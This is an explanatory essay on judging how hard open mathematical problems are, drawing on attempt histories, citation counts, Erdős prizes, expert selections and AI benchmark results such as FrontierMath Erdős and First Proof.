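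Brian and Larson tried and failed to solve the problem when they wrote the paper and several times afterward, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In his description for Epoch AI, Brian says that a master's student, Jacob Page, wrote a thesis on the problem and that an undergraduate, Lauren Ostrea, found *H*(7) by computer. Jörg Brendle had worked on related ideas since 2019, and Tristan van der Vlugt had corresponded with Brian about these questions.

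That makes six people, which fits the rating of 5–10, but only some of them clearly made a serious attempt at this task. Ostrea's project computed a single value, and Brendle's work was on neighbouring questions. A stricter count might be three or four. Another contributor might have left out the students, or included every colleague who spent a few hours on the problem.

Contributors can also count only the attempts they know about, and they may never hear of someone in another country who spent a year on the problem. The M<sub>23</sub> rating is especially uncertain because Epoch AI's staff supplied it. One of the problem's solvers describes its history quite differently in the announcement of a talk, *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (Jackson, 2026), which says that M<sub>23</sub> "resisted every attempt for nearly four decades". That description doesn't specify how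 many attempts there were.

AI attempts should be easier to record than human ones, since a computer can log each one. Epoch AI originally displayed models' failures on its problem pages, but stopped on 27 June 2026. Readers can still see which problems AI has solved, but the website no longer shows how many attempts at the others have failed.

A simple count of attempts also ignores how many used the same method. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Alon said that the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about graphs, had received considerable attention over the years, yet its proof was surprisingly short. The many failed attempts had evidently missed at least one short argument.

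Brian had already wondered whether the approach GPT-5.4 Pro used to solve the hypergraph problem might be possible, but "it seemed hard to work out". A count of attempts does not record that a promising approach was left unfinished, though someone who knew this would have had good reason to think the problem easier than five to ten failures suggest.

A history of attempts is evidence only about the exact version of the problem that people tried. Solving some benchmark problems means setting a new record, such as finding a curve with more rational points than any known one. Epoch AI includes these only if people have put significant effort into breaking the current record. Once somebody breaks it, Epoch AI marks the problem as solved and by default does not count further improvements, because the new record will usually have received less attention than the old one.

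### Partial results, obstacles and failed methods

Written records of earlier work are often more useful than the number of people who did it. In his notes on the hypergraph problem, for instance, Brian explained why he and his colleagues suspected that the lower bound would be easier to improve than the upper bound. Page's thesis had already improved the lower bound for most values of *n*, the proof of the original bound seemed "coarse and inefficient", and the upper bound was much harder to prove. GPT-5.4 Pro later improved the lower bound.

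They also ruled out a computer search, which would have to examine about 10<sup>163</sup> hypergraphs even with *n* = 15 and some optimistic shortcuts. This was good evidence that a solution needed an idea, but not that the idea would be hard to find. The group's consensus was that any improvement would require "some kind of conceptual breakthrough", but several models found an improvement within a few months of the benchmark's launch.

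Attempts on M<sub>23</sub> have met a specific obstacle. The inverse Galois problem asks whether every finite group is the symmetry group of some polynomial with rational coefficients. The finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, include 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Between 1984 and 1989, mathematicians used the rigidity method and its refinements to find suitable polynomials for all of the sporadic groups except M<sub>23</sub>. Roughly, the method looks for types of symmetry in the group that fit together in essentially only one way, and a general theorem then guarantees a polynomial.

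M<sub>23</sub> was the exception. In *The Mathieu group M<sub>23</sub> is a Galois group over Q*, Poonen (2026) explains that the rigidity method "does not quite work" for it. Poonen, Jackson and four colleagues succeeded by using what he calls a "miracle", which they still cannot explain conceptually. Experts had used the standard method successfully on 25 similar groups and had every reason to try it on the last one, so the earlier record was strong evidence that this method would fail there, but weaker evidence about other approaches.

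The dates of earlier work also help in estimating a problem's hardness. Roe wrote in Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2* that the last major work on describing such groups took place in the 1980s. Mathematicians already had a description for the *p*-adic numbers for every prime *p* greater than 2. Roe thought the remaining case was difficult largely because the answer was "likely to be messy", and did not expect it to need major new concepts. He hoped this would make it a good problem for AI. About four decades had passed without a solution, but his note suggests that few mathematicians were working on the problem for much of that time.

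Partial results can also show which part of a problem is hard. A book graph *B*<sub>*n*</sub> consists of *n* triangles that share an edge. The open question in Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* is whether, for every *n*, there is a graph on 4*n* − 2 points that contains no *B*<sub>*n*−1</sub> and whose complement, the graph of all the missing connections, contains no *B*<sub>*n*</sub>. Mathematicians proved in 1978 that no larger graph can have this property. They later found suitable graphs for every *n* up to 21 and for an infinite family of larger values.

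In 2026, AI systems added more infinite families and completed the list up to *n* = 56. Some of the new families came from constructions already in the literature. By late September, nobody had found a construction that works for every *n*. The cases up to 56 were evidently easier than the general problem, and anyone who claims to have solved that problem will have to explain how the solution goes beyond the known families.

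A lack of partial results is harder to interpret, partly because they are easier to get for some questions than for others. The book graph problem has a separate case for every *n*, so people can make progress one case at a time, but an expert may work on a single yes-or-no question for a year without getting any partial results.

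## Estimating hardness from citations, mentions and automated rankings

People who try a problem and fail usually publish nothing, but a computer can easily count the papers that mention the problem. Each mention brings the problem to new readers, some of whom may try it, so a problem that appears in thousands of papers has probably had more attempts than one that appears in three.

The number of serious attempts at a problem depends on both how many papers mention it and how often a mention leads to an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 papers mention one problem, mostly in passing, and one mention in 500 leads somebody to work on it. That problem gets two attempts. Another problem appears in only 20 papers, but specialists wrote them for other specialists, and one mention in four leads to an attempt, so it gets five.

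In Epoch AI's ratings of benchmark problems, the Galois problem for M<sub>23</sub> and the hypergraph problem had the same rating for serious attempts, although about ten times as many mathematicians were highly familiar with the first. If the share of people familiar with a problem who try it can vary this much, one problem needs far more than ten times as many mentions as another before the difference is good evidence that people have tried it more.

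### The hundred most-mentioned problems

The first AI solutions fitted the view that AI solves only obscure problems. Scientific American described them as solutions to "a number of minor longstanding problems", and most came from the tail of Bloom's list. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine still reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been on Erdős's problems.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at famous problems instead. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four, and the years from 1992 to 2025 together produced fewer than 32. djbinder attributes the recent wave to AI systems and to people with heavy AI assistance. The best-known result is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros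 of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year. For a list of about 100 problems, this is close to the rate of 1% a year or less that Bergal found for Wikipedia's conjectures, as did Hisano and Sornette. Until 2026, the most-mentioned problems were evidently solved about as slowly as other famous ones. The pace of the last six months is at least 70 times the earlier average.

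This refutes the claim that AI solves only obscure problems. The weaker claim that it solves mainly obscure ones may still be true, because there are far more obscure problems than famous ones. But AI does not seem to solve a smaller share of the famous ones. By Willems's figures, roughly 820 Erdős problems were open at some point between September 2025 and October 2026, and contributors marked 177 of them, about 22%, as resolved. If neglect were the main reason AI could solve problems, we would expect this list, which includes many obscure questions, to have a higher share resolved than djbinder's top 100. Instead, the top 100 had 32% resolved in half the time. The comparison is rough, since much of the Erdős period came before the strongest systems, and companies have probably spent more computing time on each famous problem.

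The date of the count can also affect a ranking like this. When somebody solves a famous conjecture, a burst of new papers follows, and counting those papers can lift the problem into the top 100. A few months of extra papers should make little difference for problems that mathematicians have discussed for decades, but they could matter more near the bottom of the list.

### Famous conjectures that few people tried to disprove

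The search for a counterexample can be neglected even when a conjecture is much discussed. If nearly everyone believes the conjecture, the people who work on it mostly try to prove it. An AI system that finds a counterexample may therefore have succeeded where hardly anyone had looked.

In August 2026, some evidence suggested that this explained AI's best results. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples. His examples include the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one polynomial map can undo another. He added that language models could also prove difficult statements.

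By December the pattern had disappeared. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports almost the same share, 78 of 372, for OpenAI's October release. The gap between AI and people is too small to mean much, since even with 100 results in each group, a difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance. But if AI's successes on well-known problems came mainly from looking for counterexamples that people had neglected, the AI share should be much higher than the human one.

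These shares depend on what counts as a counterexample, which Gowers shows is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, there is a number *N* beyond which no exceptions occur, so *N* is a counterexample to the statement that every number has a larger exception. Nobody would describe Vinogradov's theorem that way, because the work was in proving the result for all large odd numbers, and *N* came from that proof.

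Gowers does count another of OpenAI's summer results as a counterexample. It concerns the smallest number of points for which every colouring of the connections between them in *k* colours contains a triangle of a single colour, and shows that this number grows faster than exponentially in *k*. Someone else might call that a lower bound, so comparing AI with people within one analysis is safer than comparing shares from different analyses, as long as the same definition applies to both groups.

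### Asking language models which problems matter

Counting mentions doesn't involve judging the problems themselves, but language models can judge them cheaply. The website ProofAtlas, where AI agents work together on proofs, publishes a ranking based on such judgments, *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). For the 6 October edition, language models compared pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273, and a statistical model combined their judgments into scores.

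The standard method for this is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each problem *i* a score *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and assumes that a judge prefers problem *i* to problem *j* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. A computer then finds the scores that make the actual judgments most likely. With enough comparisons, this can rank two problems that no judge compared directly.

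ProofAtlas also weights its judges, giving OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models 1.00, the Chinese GLM models 0.95 and DeepSeek's models 0.90. To estimate the uncertainty, the site recalculated the scores 1,000 times from random resamples of the comparisons. This shows how much a rank depends on which comparisons the models happened to make, but it cannot detect a mistake that the models share, such as overrating the same famous conjecture.

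ProofAtlas describes the ranking as a measure of importance, not as expert consensus or a prediction of which problems will be solved next. The criteria include the significance of a solution, reach across fields, and fame, but not difficulty. Epoch AI also sorts its benchmark problems by significance, but relies on the opinions of mathematicians. The models' judgments are probably not independent of mention counts, since fame is one of the criteria and the models learned about these problems largely from texts that mention them. If the models' ranking agrees with a ranking by mentions, that adds little to what either shows alone.

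Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 ranked problems among those in OpenAI's October release, so a high rank does not put a problem out of AI's reach. The list's status labels are more useful than its ranks for estimating hardness. They mark 243 problems as open with some subcases solved. A solved subcase usually means that somebody worked on the problem long enough to prove something, although AI may have solved some of the recent ones. Another 238 problems are marked only "open", so it is unclear whether anyone has made progress on them.

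### A notability scale that leaves out difficulty

VibeMathed, an online catalogue of open problems that AI has helped to solve, rates from 0 to 100 how much mathematicians cared about a problem just before it was solved. A language model can assign the scores, using a set of problems whose scores the editors have fixed. The table gives some reference points.

| Score | Example | Standing |
|---|---|---|
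| 100 | Riemann hypothesis | The top of the scale |
| about 80 | Collatz conjecture | Extremely famous, but isolated from other mathematics |
| 65 | Jacobian conjecture | Notorious across a major field |
| 55 | Cycle double cover conjecture | The focus of a subfield |
| 40 | Unit distance problem | Well known within a field |
| 15 | Erdős Problem 1196 | Established within a speciality |
| 10 | Erdős Problem 1217 | A typical numbered Erdős problem |
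| 5 | A conjecture generated by the computer program Graffiti | Hardly known |

A long record of published attempts and partial results raises a problem's score, so a high score is some evidence that people have seriously tried the problem. Difficulty and age alone do not raise it. A numbered Erdős problem would typically get about 10 whether it needs an afternoon's work or a new theory. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that people haven't seriously tried a problem. For example, Problem 1196, which is about primitive sets (sets in which no number divides another), scores only 15, although Jared Lichtman spent four years on a closely related conjecture.

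The scale is more useful for tracking how well known the problems solved by AI are. The highest score was 40 in May 2026, for the unit distance problem. It rose to 55 on 10 July with the cycle double cover conjecture, to 65 on 20 July with the Jacobian conjecture, and to 100 in November with the Riemann hypothesis. AI therefore progressed quickly to problems that interest mathematicians more, but the scores don't measure how quickly the difficulty of those problems rose.

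### Asking a model which problems are tractable

OpenConjecture, a dataset from spring 2026, comes closer to estimating difficulty. Its first version contained 890 conjectures from papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2 February and 17 March. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how interesting and how tractable each conjecture was. The tractability scale runs from conjectures that an expert could settle in an afternoon to those that would need a fundamentally new idea.

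The larger GPT-5.4 then attempted the 20 conjectures that had seemed most tractable, and reported proving two and disproving four. It also tried to translate six of its arguments into Lean, and four of the resulting files passed Lean's checks. One of the two failures seems to have exposed a mistake in the original argument. The dataset's creators are not experts in these fields and did not check whether the Lean statements matched the conjectures.

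GPT-5.4 answered a respectable six of the 20 conjectures, but this doesn't show that the ratings work, because it did not attempt any with lower ratings. If it could also have answered six of 20 chosen at random, the ratings would be useless for predicting its success. A fair test would include conjectures from every part of the scale and report the success rate for each part.

Even then, the test would show only that one OpenAI model can predict what another can solve. People might find different conjectures hard. The ratings also varied by field, and the creators could not explain why. GPT-5-mini tended to rate conjectures in representation theory as both interesting and tractable, and those in algebraic topology as interesting but less tractable. This could reflect a real difference between the fields or a bias in the model.

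### Mentions without attempts

Papers often mention a famous problem without trying to solve it. Before November, many number theorists proved theorems that began "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and their papers count as mentions even if they never tried to prove the hypothesis. Computer scientists routinely mention P versus NP to explain why they don't expect a fast algorithm for some other problem.

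Software can find such passages but does not necessarily distinguish them from real attempts. SciLag's *What is Problem Mining?* describes a tool that scans the full texts of arXiv papers for discussions of open problems and displays short extracts. A reader could use these to tell which papers work on a problem and which only mention it, a difference that a count of mentions does not show.

Citations are a worse guide to a problem's hardness when they are to a whole paper. Problem 339 is one of many questions in a long paper by Erdős and Graham, so the paper's hundreds of citations don't show how many people tried that problem. Repeated mentions by one author can also mislead. Erdős posed Problem 707 many times, although a short argument disproves the version with the prize.

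Counting mentions also requires deciding which of them are about the same problem. ProofAtlas puts the abc conjecture and Szpiro's conjecture, two closely related statements about whole numbers and elliptic curves, in one family, but a search for "abc conjecture" would miss a paper that discusses only Szpiro's. ProofAtlas also lists an Arnold conjecture, an Arnold chord conjecture and an Arnold–Givental conjecture, and a search for "Arnold" would mix up all three. Searching for a name would not have helped with Problem 1089, because the mathematicians who answered it described the same quantity in different terms.

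New conjectures have had little time to collect mentions. One of the conjectures GPT-5.4 disproved in the OpenConjecture test came from a machine-learning paper published in 2025, and its low count would mostly reflect its age. Comparing each problem only with others of the same age would help, but a conjecture a few weeks old has almost no mentions to count. Counts based on arXiv also understate the attention very old problems have received, because arXiv opened in 1991 and lacks most of what specialists wrote in the 1960s.

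### Obscure problems that are hard

A low count does not show that a problem is easy. Many of the 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark are little known outside their specialities, but the best system solved only 3% of them in the standard test. Bloom could not have identified them as difficult from mention counts alone.

In Tao's more extreme example, anyone can create an open problem by asking for the 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup>th digit of π. He notes that most problems generated this way are not worth attention, and that some are "too easy or too impossible" for anyone to learn much by trying known techniques on them. Nobody writes papers about either kind, so a problem with no mentions may be trivial or out of reach.

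A high count shows that many mathematicians knew about a problem, so obscurity doesn't explain the 32 solutions in djbinder's top 100. The count alone doesn't show that anyone had seriously tried to solve those problems. Many experts may have tried and failed, or most may have considered the problem hopeless and left it alone.

Counting only the papers that prove something about a problem, such as a special case or a weaker bound, would better estimate the number of serious attempts, but it would still miss every attempt that produced nothing publishable. Mathematicians rarely publish their useful failures, although ProofAtlas preserves those of its AI agents so that other agents can learn from them.

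## Estimating hardness from expert judgment

Experts can often tell which open problems in their field are hard, even if nobody has recorded who tried them. Erdős made many such judgments public by offering money for solutions.

### Erdős's prizes

The size of a prize reflected how important or difficult Erdős thought a problem was, so the amount alone does not show which he had in mind. Some offers are easier to interpret. *All Problems*, the index of UCSD's website on his graph theory problems, lists two prizes for a question about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a graph must be before a certain pattern is unavoidable. One is $100 for settling whether a certain limit exists, and the other is $250 for finding its value. Finding the value also shows that the limit exists, so the larger prize is for the harder task.

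Erdős also offered $1,000 for the three-set case of the sunflower conjecture, which is about collections of sets in which every two sets share the same elements. He expected this case to contain "the whole difficulty".

The absence of a prize is weak evidence that a problem is easy. UCSD's index lists a $250 prize for a lower bound on the Ramsey numbers *r*(4, *n*) but none for the same question about *r*(*k*, *n*), which is at least as hard because it includes *r*(4, *n*) as a special case.

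Prizes also reflected earlier attempts and encouraged new ones. In a passage that UCSD reproduces, Erdős wrote that the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of his favourite problems, which had "often acquired a cash reward". Graham told Quanta Magazine (2017) that Endre Szemerédi, who solved one prize problem, took it up because he "could certainly use the money". An open problem with a large prize has therefore probably had more attempts than a similar one without a prize.

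The amounts are a rough guide to hardness at best. Erdős made his offers over several decades, while the dollar lost much of its value. His largest offers could also be impulsive. Graham thought that $10,000 for a result on gaps between prime numbers was a bit "rash", and he contributed half of it himself when five mathematicians earned the prize. The $1,000 version of Problem 707 turned out to have an elementary disproof of about a page.

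### Bloom's selection

For FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI published in September 2026, Bloom chose the 65 problems that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting of the 652 then open in his database. He had criticised the use of the whole database as an AI benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and how much work people had already done on them.

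Epoch AI explains that a problem qualified if a person's proof or disproof of it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty, and when a problem had several versions, he usually chose the hardest. For Problem 138, for example, the benchmark uses the question of whether the *k*th root of *W*(*k*) grows without limit, rather than a variant about the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) that AlphaProof Nexus had settled.

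The 65 problems became 68 conjectures because an AI system has to prove or disprove a definite statement. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for instance, asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective". It favours his own interests, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets. It also differs from Erdős's ranking by prize money, since many of the chosen problems have no prize and Bloom left out some open problems with large ones. Like the prizes, the selection reflects both difficulty and interest, so a very hard problem that few people care about would not have qualified.

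### The benchmark run

Each system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must write a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. It has no internet access, but it can use computer algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that the system has not altered the statement.

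Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, Problems 74 and 126. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

The score of two depends on Epoch AI's spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore actually cost $545 to $572 each. It also disproved Problem 1 in the same run, but Epoch AI did not count this result because it cost $405. The failures are slightly more informative than the stated budget suggests, because each attempt could use nearly twice that amount.

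### Repeated attempts

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. These extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, so they do not count toward the benchmark score. The table covers all of the model's attempts, including the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Bloom's description of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Elementary |
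| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Elementary and reasonably short |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Uses linear algebra |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | Surprisingly short and elegant |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | Probably the most difficult of the five |

GPT-6 Astra solved these five conjectures in 14 of 20 attempts but solved none of the other 56 in 172 attempts, although all 61 had looked hard to Bloom.

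Problem 126 suggests one reason for the split. It concerns the number of primes that divide at least one of the pairwise sums of *n* different positive whole numbers. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this number is at least a constant multiple of log *n*, and Erdős later asked several times for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that it is at least a constant multiple of √*n*. The system's four successful attempts seem to include three different arguments, which give different powers of *n*. A system has more chances to solve a problem that has several short solutions, but nobody can know that a problem has them before someone solves it.

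Some of the 56 unsolved conjectures may be no harder for GPT-6 Astra than Problem 548, which it solved in one of three attempts, but probably not many. If three of the 56 had a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, and each got three attempts, the chance that all nine attempts would fail would be only 2.6%. Much lower success rates are harder to rule out. If every attempt on the 56 had a 1% chance of success, there would still be an 18% chance that all 172 would fail. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they probably are not.

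According to Epoch AI, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, 12 more than GPT-6 Astra had solved in its tests. Epoch AI updates the list by hand and had not added to it by 23 November, so the current number may be higher. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372 of them, or 9%. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent a similar amount on an attempt, so a larger budget per problem is unlikely to be the main reason that OpenAI's model succeeded where GPT-6 Astra had failed. OpenAI's model may simply be better, or it may have benefited from the freedom to work without Lean, since only 42% of its results came with a complete Lean proof.

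A quarter of Bloom's selection was solved within about two months of publication. This does not show that he chose badly, because the problems he passed over may have been solved faster. To test his judgment, one would compare the share solved among his 65 problems with the share among the other 587. The comparison would still be imperfect, since companies have more reason to spend computing time on problems an expert has called important.

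### What the Lean requirement hides

On some of the problems it failed, GPT-6 Astra may have found a proof but been unable to write it in Lean, since it also had to prove any known theorem missing from Lean's library. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI points out that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove one deep result from first principles. A system that found the same solution during the benchmark run would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the Lean proof and received the same score as a system with no useful idea.

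This probably affects which conjectures a system can solve as well as how many. Bloom describes the solutions to Problems 74 and 126 as elementary and the one to Problem 548 as short, and such arguments are the easiest to write in Lean. GPT-6 Astra may have found a good approach to some of the 56 unsolved conjectures that relied on too much existing theory to formalize.

Bloom noted this drawback in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* on FrontierMath: Open Problems, its other benchmark of unsolved problems. He wrote that in many areas formalising an argument is much harder than finding an intuitive one that seems to work. Open Problems avoids Lean by using only problems whose answers a program can check. But most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which such a program cannot check, so FrontierMath Erdős can include a much wider range of questions.

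### Judging before or after the solution

Mathematicians disagree about how well anyone can judge a problem's difficulty before it is solved. Epoch AI's benchmark consists of problems that people had tried and failed to solve. Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, writes in the same commentary that their open status is a "strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. His claim would be far too strong for Bloom's whole database, where many problems were open because hardly anyone had worked on them.

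Bloom is more cautious even about the problems he helped select. He says the serious study they have received "hopefully means" that they are at least somewhat difficult, but he thinks he may have to revise his view of some of them if their solutions are simpler than expected.

While Epoch AI was preparing that benchmark, it interviewed Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. He said that the best way to judge difficulty may often be to look at the proof afterwards. For example, he and Aaron Landesman solved a problem that had been open for 40 years, but they did not publish the solution in the field's leading journal because in hindsight it was "not that interesting". Litt also doubts that the time a person needs is a good measure of difficulty. A professional mathematician might take longer over an olympiad problem than the best students do, because the professional would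 try many more approaches.

Problem 548 shows how judging hardness from the proof can go wrong. It is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, that a graph with *n* ≥ *k* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points. (A tree is a connected graph with no cycles.) Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and Chung's collection of Erdős's problems described it as "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

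For every possible ordering of the graph's *n* points, GPT-6 Astra's proof counts how many points are joined to the first one. These counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, where *m* is the number of edges. The proof then shows by induction that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if some tree with *k* points is missing from the graph. Dividing by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, which proves the conjecture.

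A reader can tell from a proof whether it needed new theory, but not how hard it was to find. Someone who saw only this proof might call the problem easy, even though specialists had worked on it for decades without finding the argument and GPT-6 Astra failed in two of three attempts.

Litt himself calls judging a problem's difficulty after it has been solved "a little dangerous", because it tempts people to change their standard for what counts as hard. He suggests asking mathematicians to say in advance which problems they think are hard, which Bloom later did for FrontierMath Erdős. He also suggests asking whether a solution would have been exciting if a person had found it, and waiting a few years to see how many new results use its ideas. The last two tests measure interest and influence more than difficulty.

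In the interview, Litt said that most problems lack attention, since perhaps ten people understand the words in a given problem's statement. But he also saw mild evidence that mathematics has few easy problems left to find, because well-known conjectures seldom have very short proofs. That evidence is weaker now that AI has found short proofs of the Erdős–Sós conjecture and the cycle double cover conjecture.

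Experts also find it hard to predict what will be difficult for AI. Each problem in Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark, whose questions have known answers, was rated for the background knowledge, work and creativity it required. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Litt that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and work, but that its scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. Litt's explanation is that a person often has to work out that an intermediate result might exist, whereas a model trained on the literature has already learned it. These models are more than a year old, so the pattern may have changed.

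### Problems with known solutions

First Proof, which Tao gives as an example of better evidence, uses problems that its contributors have already solved. These problems may be neglected in the sense that almost nobody else has worked on them, but we know that at least one person has made a serious attempt at each and can say how long it took.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten problems in February and the solutions about a week later. Each problem had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and many were lemmas from larger projects, not important enough to publish on their own. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI estimates that at least five of its internal model's ten answers were probably correct. It says that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years, but that a university department with the right specialists could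 conceivably solve many of them in a week. OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry and picked the best of several answers, so this was not a test of autonomous work.

The second batch, in June, was more rigorous. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves and had the answers graded by 30 experts who did not know which system had written each one. Before the test, the contributors had to describe how difficult their problems were. The table compares their descriptions with the number of systems whose answers were correct or needed only minor revisions.

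| Problem | Field | Contributors' description of the difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days, but not weeks | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows an earlier proof, perhaps years otherwise | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Hard to judge, but closer to a "nice note" than a breakthrough | 1 of 4 |
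| 4 | Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks, with the right mix of people | 1 of 4 |
| 6 | Lattice theory | 4–5 months of serious effort by two people | 2 of 3 |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | About 3–4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8 | Matroid theory | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Not too long, once one knows the trick | 3 of 4 |
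| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

Problem 7, which took people the least time, was the only one that every system solved. Otherwise, the time people needed was a poor guide to which problems the systems would solve. Problem 6 took people by far the longest, yet two of the three systems that produced an answer solved it, and the referees judged both solutions essentially flawless. Problem 4 took its author less time, the equivalent of three or four full working days, but no system made substantial progress on the main result.

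One explanation for Problem 6 is that the authors had to discover what to prove. They spent a summer on a well-known conjecture and settled a special case, then realised during a second effort three years later that they could prove a stronger result. The AI systems received the finished statement. Litt has written that in his own work, finding the right lemma to state is often much harder than proving it. A test that supplies the statement leaves out this part of the difficulty.

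Problem 2 shows how much a problem's difficulty depends on what the solver already knows. Richard Schwartz adapted it from his published solution to a question that had been open for almost 50 years, about the shortest possible paper Möbius band. He predicted that someone who knew his paper could solve the new version fairly quickly. All three successful systems followed his earlier argument, and two reproduced even its labels without crediting him.

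Ten problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and three of the four systems used the same underlying model. The organisers also dropped two candidate problems after AI tests or searches led them to published results that easily gave the answers. None of the models in these early tests solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes. The batch was therefore harder for AI than a random sample of such problems.

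By October the best systems could solve most of a new batch of problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several AI models, solved nine of the ten problems, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the other three systems solved four, three and none. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had received passing marks on five problems in June, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring had changed. In October, for example, a wrong answer could lose points, while a blank one scored zero.

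GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's problems for a total of $36, but only 3% of Bloom's conjectures with a limit of $300 per conjecture. Part of the gap comes from the rules, since First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs and allowed web searches. But much of it probably comes from the difficulty of the problems. Mathematicians had already found a proof of at most 12 pages for every First Proof problem, whereas nobody knew whether Bloom's conjectures had short proofs, or even whether they were true.

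That guarantee also limits what First Proof can measure. A problem that took its author a year and 80 pages to solve would not qualify. Epoch AI thinks that First Proof's problems may no longer be challenging enough for the best systems. The problems also have to be replaced after each test, because the organisers publish the solutions, and replacing them is slow. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

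## What changed when AI solved well-studied problems

Neglect is a good explanation for many of the AI solutions from late 2025 and early 2026. It explains two results from the following spring less well, because specialists had published partial results on both problems and then got stuck.

### Problem 1196 and primitive sets

Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Erdős scored such a set by adding up 1/(*n* log *n*) over its members *n*. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the highest possible score approaches 1 as *x* grows.

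Before 2026, the best result was a limit of about 1.399, which Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had proved by building on earlier bounds. Lichtman had also spent four years proving that the primes have the highest score of any primitive set. He then tried to prove the 1966 conjecture but got stuck, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. In a comment on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Lichtman says he had periodically asked contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about his approach, with mixed results. In April 2026 Liam Price, who knew none of this history, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof.

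Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain and extend the method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. The method starts from chains of numbers in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set contains at most one number from any such chain. So if a random procedure generates the chain, the probabilities that the chain contains each member of the set add up to at most 1. It is therefore enough to find a procedure whose chain contains every large number *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*).

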